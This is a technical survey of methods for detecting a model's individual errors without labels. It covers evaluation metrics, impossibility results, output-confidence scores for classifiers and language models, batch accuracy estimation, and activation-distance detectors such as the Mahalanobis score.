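# Detecting Model Errors Without Labels from Explanations and Internal Signals

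## What detecting an error without a label involves

Error detection in machine learning means ranking or flagging a model's individual answers by how likely they are to be wrong. It is needed after deployment, when a classifier reads chest X-rays or a language model answers questions and nobody checks each output against the truth. Researchers have studied the problem under several names, and *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) identifies four fields with this same stated purpose, each with its own metrics and baselines. The obvious evidence is the model's confidence, such as the probability it gives its own answer. Other work uses the numbers the model computes before it produces the answer.

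A model *f* takes an input *x* and returns an answer *f*(*x*). The correct answer *y* is the input's label. Let the correctness mark *E* be 1 if *f*(*x*) differs from *y* and 0 otherwise. *E* is unknown when the model is used. A detector computes a score *s*(*x*) from the input, the model and its output, and flags the answer when *s*(*x*) exceeds a threshold *τ*. Many papers instead use a confidence score and flag low values, which is equivalent.

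*DOCTOR* (Granese, Romanelli and colleagues, 2021) shows that the best possible score for detecting errors is the probability that the model is wrong given the input. Nobody can compute this probability without knowing how labels depend on inputs, and even this ideal score makes mistakes. If *D* is the distance between the distribution of inputs the model gets right and the distribution of inputs it gets wrong, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), then for any detector, the share of right answers it flags plus the share of wrong answers it misses is at least 1 − *D*. When *D* is 0.6, the two rates add up to at least 40%. Activations are computed from the input by fixed arithmetic, so a detector that uses them cannot beat this bound. At most, they make information that is already in the input easier to use.

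Estimating a model's overall accuracy is related to finding its individual errors, but easier. Someone can know that 5% of a model's answers are wrong without knowing which ones to discard. *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) poses both problems and treats finding individual errors as the more challenging.

Three kinds of internal evidence are common. One is the network's activations (also called hidden states), the vectors of numbers that its successive layers produce as they turn an input into an output. A detector can compare the vector for a new input with those for earlier inputs and treat a large distance as a reason to suspect an error.

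An attribution gives each part of the input, such as a pixel or a word, a score for how much it contributed to the output. Scores drawn over an image form a saliency map. If a pneumonia classifier's saliency map highlights a corner of the X-ray but not the lungs, one might trust the classifier's answer less.

A probe is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum of activations, trained to predict some property of the input or the answer. Here that property is usually whether the answer is correct. Training a probe takes labelled examples, so "without labels" needs a definition.

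### What "without labels" can mean

In the weakest sense of detecting an error without a label, the answer being checked has no label, but earlier answers to the same kind of question do. Someone marks a few thousand answers as right or wrong, fits a detector to them, and applies it to the rest. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) begins this way. It randomly split the test patients of one dataset, fitted the weights of its combined scores on 3,080 of them, and measured every score on the other 3,081.

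The same study then applied the scores at other hospitals, where the phrase has the stronger meaning that no labels are available for this task or site, though some exist elsewhere. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) considers only this setting, with labelled data from a source and only inputs from the target.

In the strictest sense, detecting an error without a label means using no record of whether answers are correct at any stage, perhaps because people cannot grade the task. The boundary is not sharp, however. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) call their setting unsupervised because their detectors learn from no examples of failure, but the detectors do learn from the classifier's training images, which have labels. When the researchers used those labels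 to remove the images that the classifier got wrong, the average share of errors caught by one simple detector rose slightly, from 0.75 to 0.77.

Whichever sense a study uses, it needs labels to test its detector. Researchers withhold the correct answers while the detector runs, then use them to check its flags. Guérin and colleagues call this step easy because the standard datasets come with labels, and for image classifiers they are right. Because testing requires labels, published performance figures come from tasks whose answers somebody could grade. Those figures alone are no evidence that a detector would perform as well on a task that nobody can grade.

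### Measuring a detector

Suppose a model gives six answers, two of them wrong, and a detector assigns each answer an error score. The table lists the answers from least to most suspicious.

| Error score | Answer | Share wrong among answers accepted so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | right | 0 |
| 0.3 | right | 0 |
| 0.4 | right | 0 |
| 0.6 | wrong | 1/4 |
| 0.7 | right | 1/5 |
| 0.9 | wrong | 1/3 |

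The most common summary of a detector's performance is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of errors caught against the share of right answers falsely flagged, as the threshold moves. AUROC is also the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. Suppose there are two wrong answers, scored 0.9 and 0.6, and four right ones. If the first wrong answer outscores all four right ones and the second outscores three, then the wrong answer scores higher in seven of the eight pairs, and the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. A tied pair counts as one half, and guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

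AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones that nobody would choose. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026), a study of small language models, therefore adds a partial version that covers only false-alarm rates up to 20%, the range that matters when withholding an answer has serious consequences. Another common measure is the false-positive rate when the detection rate is fixed at 95%. The example has only two errors, so reaching 95% means catching both. This requires a threshold just under 0.6, which also flags one in four right answers, giving a false-positive rate of 25%. The meaning of this measure depends on which class a paper calls positive. In *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026), the positives are familiar inputs, so the false-positive rate is the share of unfamiliar inputs mistaken for familiar ones.

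The last column of the table gives the risk–coverage curve. Coverage is the share of answers accepted, and risk is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Averaging the risk over all six steps gives the area under the curve (AURC), which is about 0.13 here. A lower AURC is better, but even a perfect ranking would score 0.09, because a third of the model's answers are wrong and full coverage includes them.

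Researchers disagree about this dependence on the model's accuracy. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, avoid risk–coverage curves because a more accurate model can make its detector look better than it is. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) also warns against comparing AURC across models with different error rates. Jaeger and colleagues recommend AURC because it counts accuracy, since some detection methods change the model. In one of their examples, ConfidNet, an extra network trained to judge a classifier's answers, had a better AUROC than a baseline that averages many randomly perturbed runs of the classifier. But on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the averaging also brought accuracy to 75.5%, against 73.3% with ConfidNet, and gave a better AURC (0.067 against 0.073).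 AUROC seems the cleaner choice for comparing signals that flag the errors of one fixed model, since accuracy is the same for all of them.

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) points out that AURC also gives great weight to errors made with high confidence. Among six answers, an error ranked most confident adds almost fifteen times as much to the average as one ranked least confident. The paper's alternative divides the undetected errors by all answers instead of by accepted answers, which lowers the ratio to six. This changed the ranking of methods on five of the paper's six datasets.

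These numbers all mean little when one of the two classes is tiny. In *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026), two small language models answered 200 trivia questions each and got only 5 to 12 right. The 95% intervals around the AUROCs were between 0.13 and 0.36 wide. On one of the models, the best and worst detectors scored 0.836 and 0.691, but with intervals that wide, the difference could easily be due to chance.

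#### What a flag is worth

AUROC also doesn't account for how rare errors are, though the share of flagged answers that are wrong depends on the error rate. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong (a base rate of 5%), and a detector catches 80% of the errors but also flags 20% of the right answers. It flags 40 wrong answers and 190 right ones, so about one flag in six marks a real error. The 770 unflagged answers still contain 10 errors. A person who reviews the 230 flagged answers finds 40 errors, while 230 answers picked at random would contain 11 or 12 on average. The detector is therefore useful for choosing which answers to review, but it raises far too many false alarms to be used for deleting answers automatically.

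The general formula, which *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) sets out, gives the share of flags that are right (the precision) from the base rate *p*, the detection rate *t* and the false-alarm rate *a*:

precision = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*a*)

If half the answers were wrong, 80% of the same detector's flags would be right. If 1% were wrong, only 4% would be, although the AUROC would be the same. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) makes the same point about tools that predict violent crime. At an AUROC of 0.70, a "high-risk" flag is right about 70% of the time when the base rate is 50%, and about 10% of the time when it is 3%. Detectors that read hidden states have the same problem. The one in *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) looks for the point where a language model's text starts to go wrong, which happens at 2.4% of tokens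 (words or pieces of words). Its AUROC is 0.895, but the area under its precision–recall curve, roughly its average precision across detection rates, is 0.362. Guessing would give 0.024, so the signal is real, but most flags at a typical threshold would still be false alarms.

### Why some assumption is always needed

A detector's score depends on the input, the model and the output. Two cases could share all three and differ only in which answers are correct. Every activation, attribution, probe output and score would be the same in both cases, so the detector would flag the same answers even if they were wrong in one case and right in the other.

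Garg and colleagues prove that even complete knowledge of the labelled source data and the target inputs does not determine an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy, unless the evaluator's assumptions leave exactly one possible rule connecting target inputs to labels. For the proof, they suppose that two rules remain and choose a classifier that matches the second on every input where the two differ. Its error is higher if the first rule is true than if the second is, and the evaluator cannot tell from the data which is true.

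Two standard assumptions about how data change between places can imply different errors, as an example with invented numbers shows. At hospital A, half the patients are sick. A shadow appears on the X-rays of 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy, and the model answers "sick" whenever it finds a shadow. At hospital B, nobody has labels, and 320 of 1,000 X-rays have a shadow. One assumption, label shift, is that the disease looks the same at B but is rarer. Then 200 patients are sick, and 160 of the 320 "sick" answers are wrong, along with 40 of the 680 "healthy" ones. The other, covariate shift, is that a shadow means what it meant at A, so 80% of patients with a shadow are sick, as are 20% of those without one. Then 64 of the "sick" answers are wrong, along with 136 of the "healthy" ones. The images, the model's outputs and the total of 200 errors are the same in both cases. But under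 label shift a detector should concentrate on the "sick" answers, while under covariate shift it has no reason to prefer either group, since a fifth of each is wrong.

A related theorem concerns hallucinations, the fluent false statements that language models produce. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, represent each possible world by the set of statements true in it. A detector receives true statements one by one, may check whether the model would produce any given statement, and must eventually settle whether the model ever produces a false one. For most collections of possible worlds, no detector can do this from true examples alone. Intuitively, a true example never rules out a world in which more statements are true. If the detector also receives statements that an expert has marked as false, the task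 becomes possible for every countable collection. The theorem concerns worst cases and a verdict on the model as a whole, so it does not rule out signals that are right more often than not. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same point about internal signals.

Detectors that measure distances between activations assume that errors look unusual, so they miss the mistakes a model makes on ordinary-looking inputs. Trained probes assume that a relation learned on other data also holds on the new data. The accuracy estimator that Garg and colleagues propose makes the same assumption. It finds a confidence threshold such that the share of source answers below it equals the source error rate, then reuses that threshold on the target. The estimator was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods across a wide range of shifts,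 but Garg and colleagues also prove that it must fail on others.

Without labels, a method can check whether a model's answers are logically consistent. A statement and its negation cannot both be true, so a model that affirms both has made at least one error, but a consistent set of falsehoods passes this test. Methods that compare several models assume that the models err independently. If so, two models that are each wrong on 10% of questions will both be wrong on only 1%, and their agreement is good evidence. If both learned the same misconceptions from the same text, they may be wrong on the same 10%, and their agreement is no evidence that they are right. A related method samples one model repeatedly, on the assumption that true answers recur while invented ones vary. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) lists several assumptions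 behind methods for estimating accuracy over a whole dataset, including that the mix of labels is known in advance.

Testing any of these assumptions fully requires a few labels, because unlabelled data would look the same if the assumption were false. In the hospital example, a radiologist who checked thirty of the "sick" answers at B would expect to find about fifteen errors in one case and six in the other.

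### Errors, unfamiliar inputs and poor calibration

Much of the literature on catching errors measures whether an input is out of distribution, meaning unlike the training data, rather than whether the model's answer is wrong. Guérin and colleagues tested how well the first substitutes for the second. They simulated a perfect detector of out-of-distribution images and counted how many of a classifier's errors it would catch, using 27 sets of such images and two network designs. The most favourable sets showed kinds of object the classifier had never learned, so all its answers on them were wrong. Even with these sets, the detector caught less than 93% of all errors in the median case, because the classifier also made mistakes on images like its training data. The detector did worse with altered or deliberately manipulated images. It would also reject correct answers. When photographs were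 brightened by a factor of two, accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, so rejecting them all would discard four correct answers for every wrong one.

A classifier's activations also don't reliably show that an input is unfamiliar. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested a network on dogs after training it on airplanes, cats and trucks. Training had not required features that separate cats from dogs, and a standard distance measure on the network's activations picked out the dogs barely better than chance (AUROC 0.537). In *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark on predicting the properties of materials, detectors that were close to chance at spotting unfamiliar inputs still ranked prediction errors better than chance in most settings. How well a detector spots unfamiliar inputs is therefore weak evidence of how well it detects errors.

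Calibration is different from the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. A model is well calibrated if, among the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% are right. Bernhardt and colleagues simulate two models that give identical answers. The first model's confidence equals its true chance of being right. The second model's confidence is the same value compressed into the range from 0.9 to 1, which makes it far too confident. Their calibration errors are 0.02 and 0.45, but both have an AUROC of 0.82 for detecting errors, because the compression doesn't change the order of the values. A model can also be perfectly calibrated when its confidence is useless for detecting errors. If it is right 95% of the time and gives every answer with 95% confidence, its calibration is perfect and its AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance.

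A hospital that sends the most doubtful tenth of its scans to a radiologist only needs the scans ranked from most to least doubtful. Calibration matters when someone has to read a score as a probability. Some calibration techniques also change the ranking, and whether they help is disputed. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) cites a claim that most calibration techniques make errors harder to detect, but argues that the right one makes them easier to detect on certain tasks.

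## Confidence read from the model's outputs

Detecting errors from a model's activations requires access to its internals and usually labelled examples. Outputs are easier to get, and for many commercial language models they are the only evidence available to users, as Wang and Zhang (2026) point out in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*. An internal signal is therefore useful only if it detects errors that output scores miss, or detects the same errors with fewer resources.

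### Scores from a single run of a classifier

A classifier with *K* classes computes one number for each class, *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, called the logits. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The classifier's answer is normally the class with the largest probability. Four scores are in common use.

| Score | Formula | An error is more likely when the score is |
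|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | largest *p*ᵢ | low |
| Margin | largest *p*ᵢ minus second largest | low |
| Entropy | −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ | high |
| Energy | −ln Σᵢ exp(*z*ᵢ) | high |

For example, logits of 3, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The margin is 0.73, the entropy is 0.52 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) and the energy is −3.17.

With two classes, the first three scores rank answers identically, because each depends only on the larger probability. With more classes, they can disagree. For example, probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 have the same maximum as 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The first answer is more doubtful by margin (0 against 0.25), but the second is more doubtful by entropy (1.04 nats against 0.69). Unlike the other three scores, energy depends on the overall size of the logits. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged and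 lowers the energy by 5. Jaeger and colleagues report an argument for using the largest logit, a close relative of energy, because softmax cancels out magnitudes that could reveal an unfamiliar input.

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a number *T* before the softmax. A *T* above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together, which corrects overconfidence. Choosing *T* requires labelled validation examples, because one picks the value that makes their correct labels most probable. The classifier's answers stay the same. With more than two classes, rescaling can change which inputs rank as more confident and so affect error detection, although Bernhardt and colleagues write that it has no effect. For example, an input with logits 3, 0 and 0 has a higher maximum probability than one with logits 2, 0 and −10 at *T* = 1 (0.91 against 0.88), but a lower one at *T* = 2 (0.69 against 0.73).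 In practice the effect seems to be small. On CIFAR-100, Traub and colleagues averaged the share of answers that were undetected errors over all thresholds, and got 5.48% with a fitted temperature and 5.46% with plain softmax.

Rounding can do more damage. When one logit is far above the rest, 32-bit arithmetic may round its probability to exactly 1, so all such answers tie. Jaeger and colleagues found rounding errors in 82% of cases when a vision transformer, a large pretrained image network, classified CIFAR-10 photographs. Switching to 64-bit numbers raised the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability from 0.859 to 0.949. Any new detector compared with the rounded version would have had an unfair advantage.

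### Repeated runs and separately trained models

Test-time augmentation runs the classifier on several altered copies of an input, such as slightly cropped or brightened ones, and averages the probabilities. This assumes the alterations don't change the correct answer. Monte Carlo dropout runs the network several times on the same input, switching off a random selection of its units each time. An ensemble consists of several networks trained from different random starting weights. All three methods give an average probability for each class, and any of the softmax scores can be computed from these averages.

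They also show how much the runs disagree. The simplest measure is the share of networks whose answer differs from the one being checked. Another is mutual information, which is the entropy of the networks' average probabilities minus the average of their individual entropies. If two networks each give two classes a probability of 0.5, the entropy of the average is 0.69 nats and the mutual information is 0. If one network instead gives the first class a probability of 1 and the other gives the second class a probability of 1, the average is the same, but the mutual information is 0.69 nats.

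Researchers usually take the first case as a sign of an ambiguous input and the second as a sign of a gap in what the networks learned. If that is right, mutual information should do best on unfamiliar kinds of input, and the average of the separate entropies should do best on familiar ones. Jaeger and colleagues tested this with Monte Carlo dropout. The average entropy did tend to do better on familiar images, but mutual information did not tend to do better on unfamiliar ones.

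Disagreement between two networks also gives a lower bound on their average error rate without labels. At least one network is wrong whenever they disagree, so their average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate. For example, if they disagree on 12% of inputs, their average error rate is at least 6%. Disagreement gives no upper bound, because both networks may make the same mistake on any input where they agree.

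### The 2022 benchmarks

Two benchmarks from 2022 tested whether more elaborate scores improved on softmax. Jaeger and colleagues built FD-Shifts to compare methods from all four research fields on the same tests. It covers six main image datasets and several sources of failure: ordinary test images, unfamiliar varieties of a known class, 15 kinds of image corruption at five strengths, and classes absent from training. Excluding the new classes, no method from the literature beat softmax across the remaining tests. Softmax here means either the maximum probability from one run or its average over 50 dropout runs, so a method had to beat both.

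Some methods beat single-run softmax on particular datasets. ConfidNet, the extra network that judges a classifier's answers from its activations, had an AURC of 0.005 on microscope images of tissue, against 0.010 for softmax. On photographs from wildlife cameras it did worse than softmax, with 0.143 against 0.062, so testing it only on tissue images would have been misleading.

The exception was new classes, particularly ones very different from the training task. When a vision transformer trained on house numbers received CIFAR-10 photographs, a distance computed from its activations did slightly better than softmax (an AURC of 0.049 against 0.053). On ordinary wildlife photographs, the same kind of distance did much worse (0.188 against 0.086). For the new-class tests, Jaeger and colleagues also removed the familiar images that the classifier got wrong, so the detector only had to separate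 new images from familiar ones, which is easier than finding all the errors. Traub and colleagues later rescored the benchmark with their corrected metric, and still no method consistently beat softmax.

Bernhardt and colleagues tested nine confidence scores on six medical datasets: colon tissue, kidney cells, abdominal CT scans, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and retinal photographs. None consistently outperformed softmax. The researchers repeated most of the comparison with two other network designs and got the same result. Ensembles raised accuracy, for example from 66.3% to 68.2% on kidney cells, but did not consistently improve the ranking of the remaining errors. TrustScore, which compares an input's activations with those of training images, did well on some datasets but clearly worse than softmax on kidney cells and chest X-rays, where the classes overlapped more in the network's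 activations.

Softmax confidence was still not a good detector in absolute terms. Its AUROC exceeded 0.75 on every dataset, but at a threshold that falsely flagged 20% of correct answers, it missed a very high share of errors on most datasets.

### Scores for language models

A language model's answer is a sequence of tokens, and the model gives each token a probability based on the question and the tokens before it. The sequence log-probability adds up their logarithms:

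log *p*(*y* | *x*) = Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) points out that this score penalises length. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of 0.35, while two tokens with 0.7 each have 0.49. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens reverses the order, since the averages are then 0.9 and 0.7 per token. Neither version accounts for different wordings of the same answer. When asked for the capital of France, a model may divide its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and a full sentence, so that each scores low even though nearly all the probability is on the same answer. *The First Token Knows* (2026) uses a variant that needs less computation, the entropy of the first token alone.

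Another method, P(True), involves showing the model a question with a proposed answer, asking whether the answer is true, and measuring the probability of the token "True". *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares self-checking of this kind with the sum and the average of the answer's token log-probabilities. In some cases, self-checking beat the average but not the sum.

Stated confidence is simpler still. The model writes a percentage or a phrase such as "fairly sure". This works with any chatbot, though Wang and Zhang caution that the number may reflect a learned style of communication more than the chance of being right. Token probabilities, if available, can refine the number. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) averages the values of the ten possible digits after "0.", weighted by the model's probability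 for each, with the digit 7 counting as 0.75. This gives a finer score than the single digit the model writes.

#### Agreement and semantic entropy

Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times, choosing tokens with some randomness, and compare the answers. The simplest agreement score is the share of samples that give the most common answer. This is easy to compute for multiple choice or arithmetic, where answers can match exactly, but scoring free text requires a way to recognise the same meaning in different words.

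Semantic entropy does this by grouping the samples into clusters. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. A separate language model usually judges entailment. If *q*₍c₎ is the share of samples in cluster *c*, then

semantic entropy = −Σ *q*₍c₎ ln *q*₍c₎

where the sum runs over the clusters. Some versions weight each sample by its probability instead of counting all samples equally.

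Suppose we ask a model ten times when a bridge opened. Seven answers mean 1932, two mean 1930 and one means 1923. The semantic entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.80 nats. If all three minority answers meant 1930, the entropy would be 0.61 nats, although the agreement score would be 0.7 in both cases. Ten answers giving ten different years would have the maximum entropy, 2.30 nats.

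If all ten answers mean 1930 and the bridge opened in 1932, the semantic entropy is zero, just as it would be for ten correct answers. No score based on a model's agreement with itself can detect errors the model repeats consistently. More samples don't help, but asking a different model might. Wang and Zhang describe work by Xue and colleagues in which comparing answers with a second model's added useful information even when the second model was weaker. Disagreement can also mislead. If someone asks for an example of a prime number, ten different answers may all be right. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) is about such questions.

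Sampling also multiplies the cost, which is one reason researchers have trained probes to predict semantic entropy from the activations of a single run.

### Comparisons from 2026

Which of these scores works best depends on the task, the model and the details of measurement. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 methods on trivia, school mathematics and programming, using five models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 families. Two agreement scores, Deg and EigV, did best overall. Both are computed from the similarity of every pair of sampled answers. Deg measures the average dissimilarity, and EigV roughly counts the distinct meanings without forcing each answer into a single cluster. Wang and Zhang tested 24 methods that need only the model's text, on four models including GPT-5-mini. No method was best in every setting, though hybrids that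 combined several kinds of evidence did well in most.

In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) studied three open models that write out long reasoning before answering. They asked the models to state their confidence with each sample, then averaged it over the samples that gave the majority answer. The combined score is the plain average of this mean confidence and the agreement score. The table shows AUROC averaged over the models and 17 tasks in three groups.

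| Score | Samples | Mathematics | Other science and engineering | Humanities and other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Combined | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Combined | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

On average, combining agreement and stated confidence with two samples beat using either score alone with eight. This is probably because the agreement score can only be 0.5 or 1 with two samples, which leaves many ties that stated confidence breaks. Results varied, and on law questions stated confidence reached only 0.594 with eight samples, while agreement reached 0.668.

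Stated confidence can be nearly useless elsewhere too. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.72 on one benchmark but 0.51, barely above chance, on another. For the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, AUROC ranged from 0.54 or lower to 0.80 or higher.

Reasoning seems to weaken scores based on token probabilities. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) compared two versions of a model that answers questions about images, one of which reasons before answering. It measured how well average token entropy ranked the answers, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is random. On pet photographs, this ranking score fell from 0.735 without reasoning to 0.086 with it. Prompting a model to reason raised its token probabilities whether its answers were right or wrong. This may be because the final answer mostly repeats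 a conclusion already reached in the reasoning.

The evidence on agreement is mixed. *The Cost of Reasoning* found that agreement became a better signal when the model reasoned. But Del and colleagues compared long and short reasoning on one text model and found that agreement was a markedly weaker signal with long reasoning.

#### The prompt can decide the comparison

The probability of an answer's tokens depends on the text that precedes them. Kim and Kang (2026) tested how much this matters in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*. They took answers from five open models on four question sets, kept each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness mark fixed, and changed only the prompt placed before the answer when they measured token probabilities. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702. Length-normalised token probability had an average of 0.568 after the bare question and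 0.757 after the prompt that had produced the answer. It was higher after the original prompt in all 20 combinations of model and question set. In eight of them, changing the prompt also changed whether stated confidence or token probability scored higher, by more than sampling error could explain.

Most of the change came from the instruction in the prompt. Asking only for a short answer, without mentioning confidence, was enough to put token probability slightly ahead of stated confidence. A fair comparison between a probe and token probabilities therefore requires a prompt that suits token probabilities. Otherwise the probe may appear to improve AUROC by almost 0.19 when a better prompt would have given the same improvement.

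Kim and Kang also inserted their own answers and asked the models to rate them. The stated confidence differed little between correct answers and plausible wrong ones, and it was higher for wrong answers that the model itself had given.

Most of the models compared here are open and modest in size, and newer systems have overtaken the commercial ones, so the figures may not hold for today's strongest models.

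### How post-training changes confidence

A base language model learns to predict the next token of existing text. Post-training turns it into an assistant through example conversations and rewards for preferred answers. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six open models before and after post-training on multiple-choice questions. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, accuracy rose from 67.7% to 73.0%, while calibration error rose from 0.04 to 0.24. Across the six models, post-training added 0.13 to the calibration error on average, and the chat format added almost 0.03 more.

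The models are overconfident partly because they rate an answer higher when it appears as their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each model identical answers, once in its own turn and once in the user's. P(True) was 0.16 higher on average when the answer appeared in the model's turn, and confidence stated in words was 0.27 higher. Presenting the model's answer as the user's therefore reduces overconfidence without retraining.

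These results concern calibration and don't show that errors became harder to rank. But training can improve the ranking. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* fine-tuned a model to state better-calibrated confidence, and the AUROC of the weighted-digit score rose from 0.836 to 0.877 on questions like those in training.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for why base models are well calibrated. They sample many answers, group them by meaning and use the share of the largest group as the confidence. If a model were right only 60% of the time when this share is 70%, lowering the probability of those answers would reduce its training loss. Because training minimises this loss, a well-trained base model should already include such an easy improvement.

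The argument requires the model to be able to predict, before it starts writing, how its answers will divide by meaning. Reasoning step by step can violate this condition, because the answer may depend on steps that the model has not yet written. The argument also fails after post-training with rewards, because that replaces the training loss with another objective. Nakkiran and colleagues proved part of this explanation and tested its predictions on models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Only base models that answered directly, in a word or a sentence, were reliably well calibrated.

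Their result matters for semantic entropy, which misses errors that a model repeats consistently across samples. If a model is calibrated in this sense, answers on which all its samples agree are almost always right, so consistent errors are rare. Post-training removes that protection, and most deployed models have been post-trained. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most benchmarks also reward confident guessing, because they give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer.

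### Estimating the accuracy of a whole batch

Confidence can also be used to estimate a model's accuracy on a whole unlabelled batch. The simplest estimate is the average confidence. It works if the model is calibrated on the new data, but it will be too high if the model is overconfident there. Temperature scaling on old data doesn't guarantee calibration on new data.

Garg and colleagues' method, average thresholded confidence, estimates a classifier's error rate as the share of unlabelled inputs whose confidence score falls below a threshold, without reading confidence as a probability of being correct. The score can be the maximum softmax probability or the negative entropy. Suppose a classifier gets 100 of 1,000 labelled scans wrong. The method sets the threshold just above the hundredth-lowest score, say at 0.62. If 500 of 2,000 unlabelled scans from a new hospital fall below 0.62,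 the estimated error rate there is 25%.

The scans below the threshold need not be the ones that the classifier got wrong. Perhaps only 60 of the 100 low-confidence answers in the source data were errors, and the other 40 errors were above the threshold. The total still comes out right, because 40 correct answers below the threshold offset 40 errors above it. In general,

errors = answers below the threshold − correct answers below it + errors above it

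The estimate is exact when the last two terms are equal. The threshold makes them equal on the source data, and the method relies on them staying equal on the target. Suppose that at the new hospital 150 of the 500 low-confidence answers are correct. If there are also 150 errors above the threshold, the estimate of 25% is right. If there are 350 errors above it, the true error rate is 35%, but the estimate is still 25% because the method counts only the answers below the threshold.

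Confident errors of this kind can arise when a classifier has learned a shortcut. If a label in the corner of the image was associated with pneumonia at the first hospital, and the second hospital puts the same label on every scan, the classifier may confidently predict pneumonia in healthy patients. Images from new classes can cause the same failure if the classifier assigns them to a known class with high confidence. The estimated error rate can also be too high, for example when a new scanner produces noisier images that lower confidence more than accuracy.

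## Distances and other statistics of a model's activations

Confidence scores use only a network's final outputs. Another family of detectors records the activations that training inputs produce, then checks whether a new input's activations are unusual compared with them. A network usually gets nearly all its training inputs right, so the recorded activations mostly come from correct answers, and unusual activations may indicate an error. Fitting such a detector requires training inputs, usually with their class labels, but no examples of the model's mistakes, although some methods use known errors to set a threshold or choose layers.

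### Distance to the class means

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) proposed the best-known score of this kind in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. Let *h*(*x*) be the vector of activations at one layer, usually the last one before the logits. Averaging these vectors over the training inputs of class *c* gives the class mean *μ*₍c₎. A covariance matrix *Σ*, shared by all classes, records how far activations typically scatter around their own class mean in each direction. The squared Mahalanobis distance from a new input to class *c* is

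*D*₍c₎² = (*h*(*x*) − *μ*₍c₎)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*h*(*x*) − *μ*₍c₎)

and the error score is the smallest of these distances.

Suppose a layer has two activations. Cats average (0, 0) and dogs average (10, 0). Within each class, the standard deviation is 2 for the first activation and 0.5 for the second, and the two are uncorrelated. The squared distance is then the squared difference in the first activation divided by 4, plus the squared difference in the second divided by 0.25.

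| Activations | *D*² to cats | *D*² to dogs | Error score | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 2.25 | 12.25 | 2.25 | 0.993 |
| (0, 2) | 16 | 41 | 16 | above 0.999 |
| (5, 0) | 6.25 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 0.5 |
| (0.2, 0.1) | 0.05 | 24.05 | 0.05 | above 0.999 |

The point (0, 2) is closer to the cat mean than (3, 0) is in ordinary distance, but it gets a much higher error score because cat activations hardly vary in its direction from the mean.

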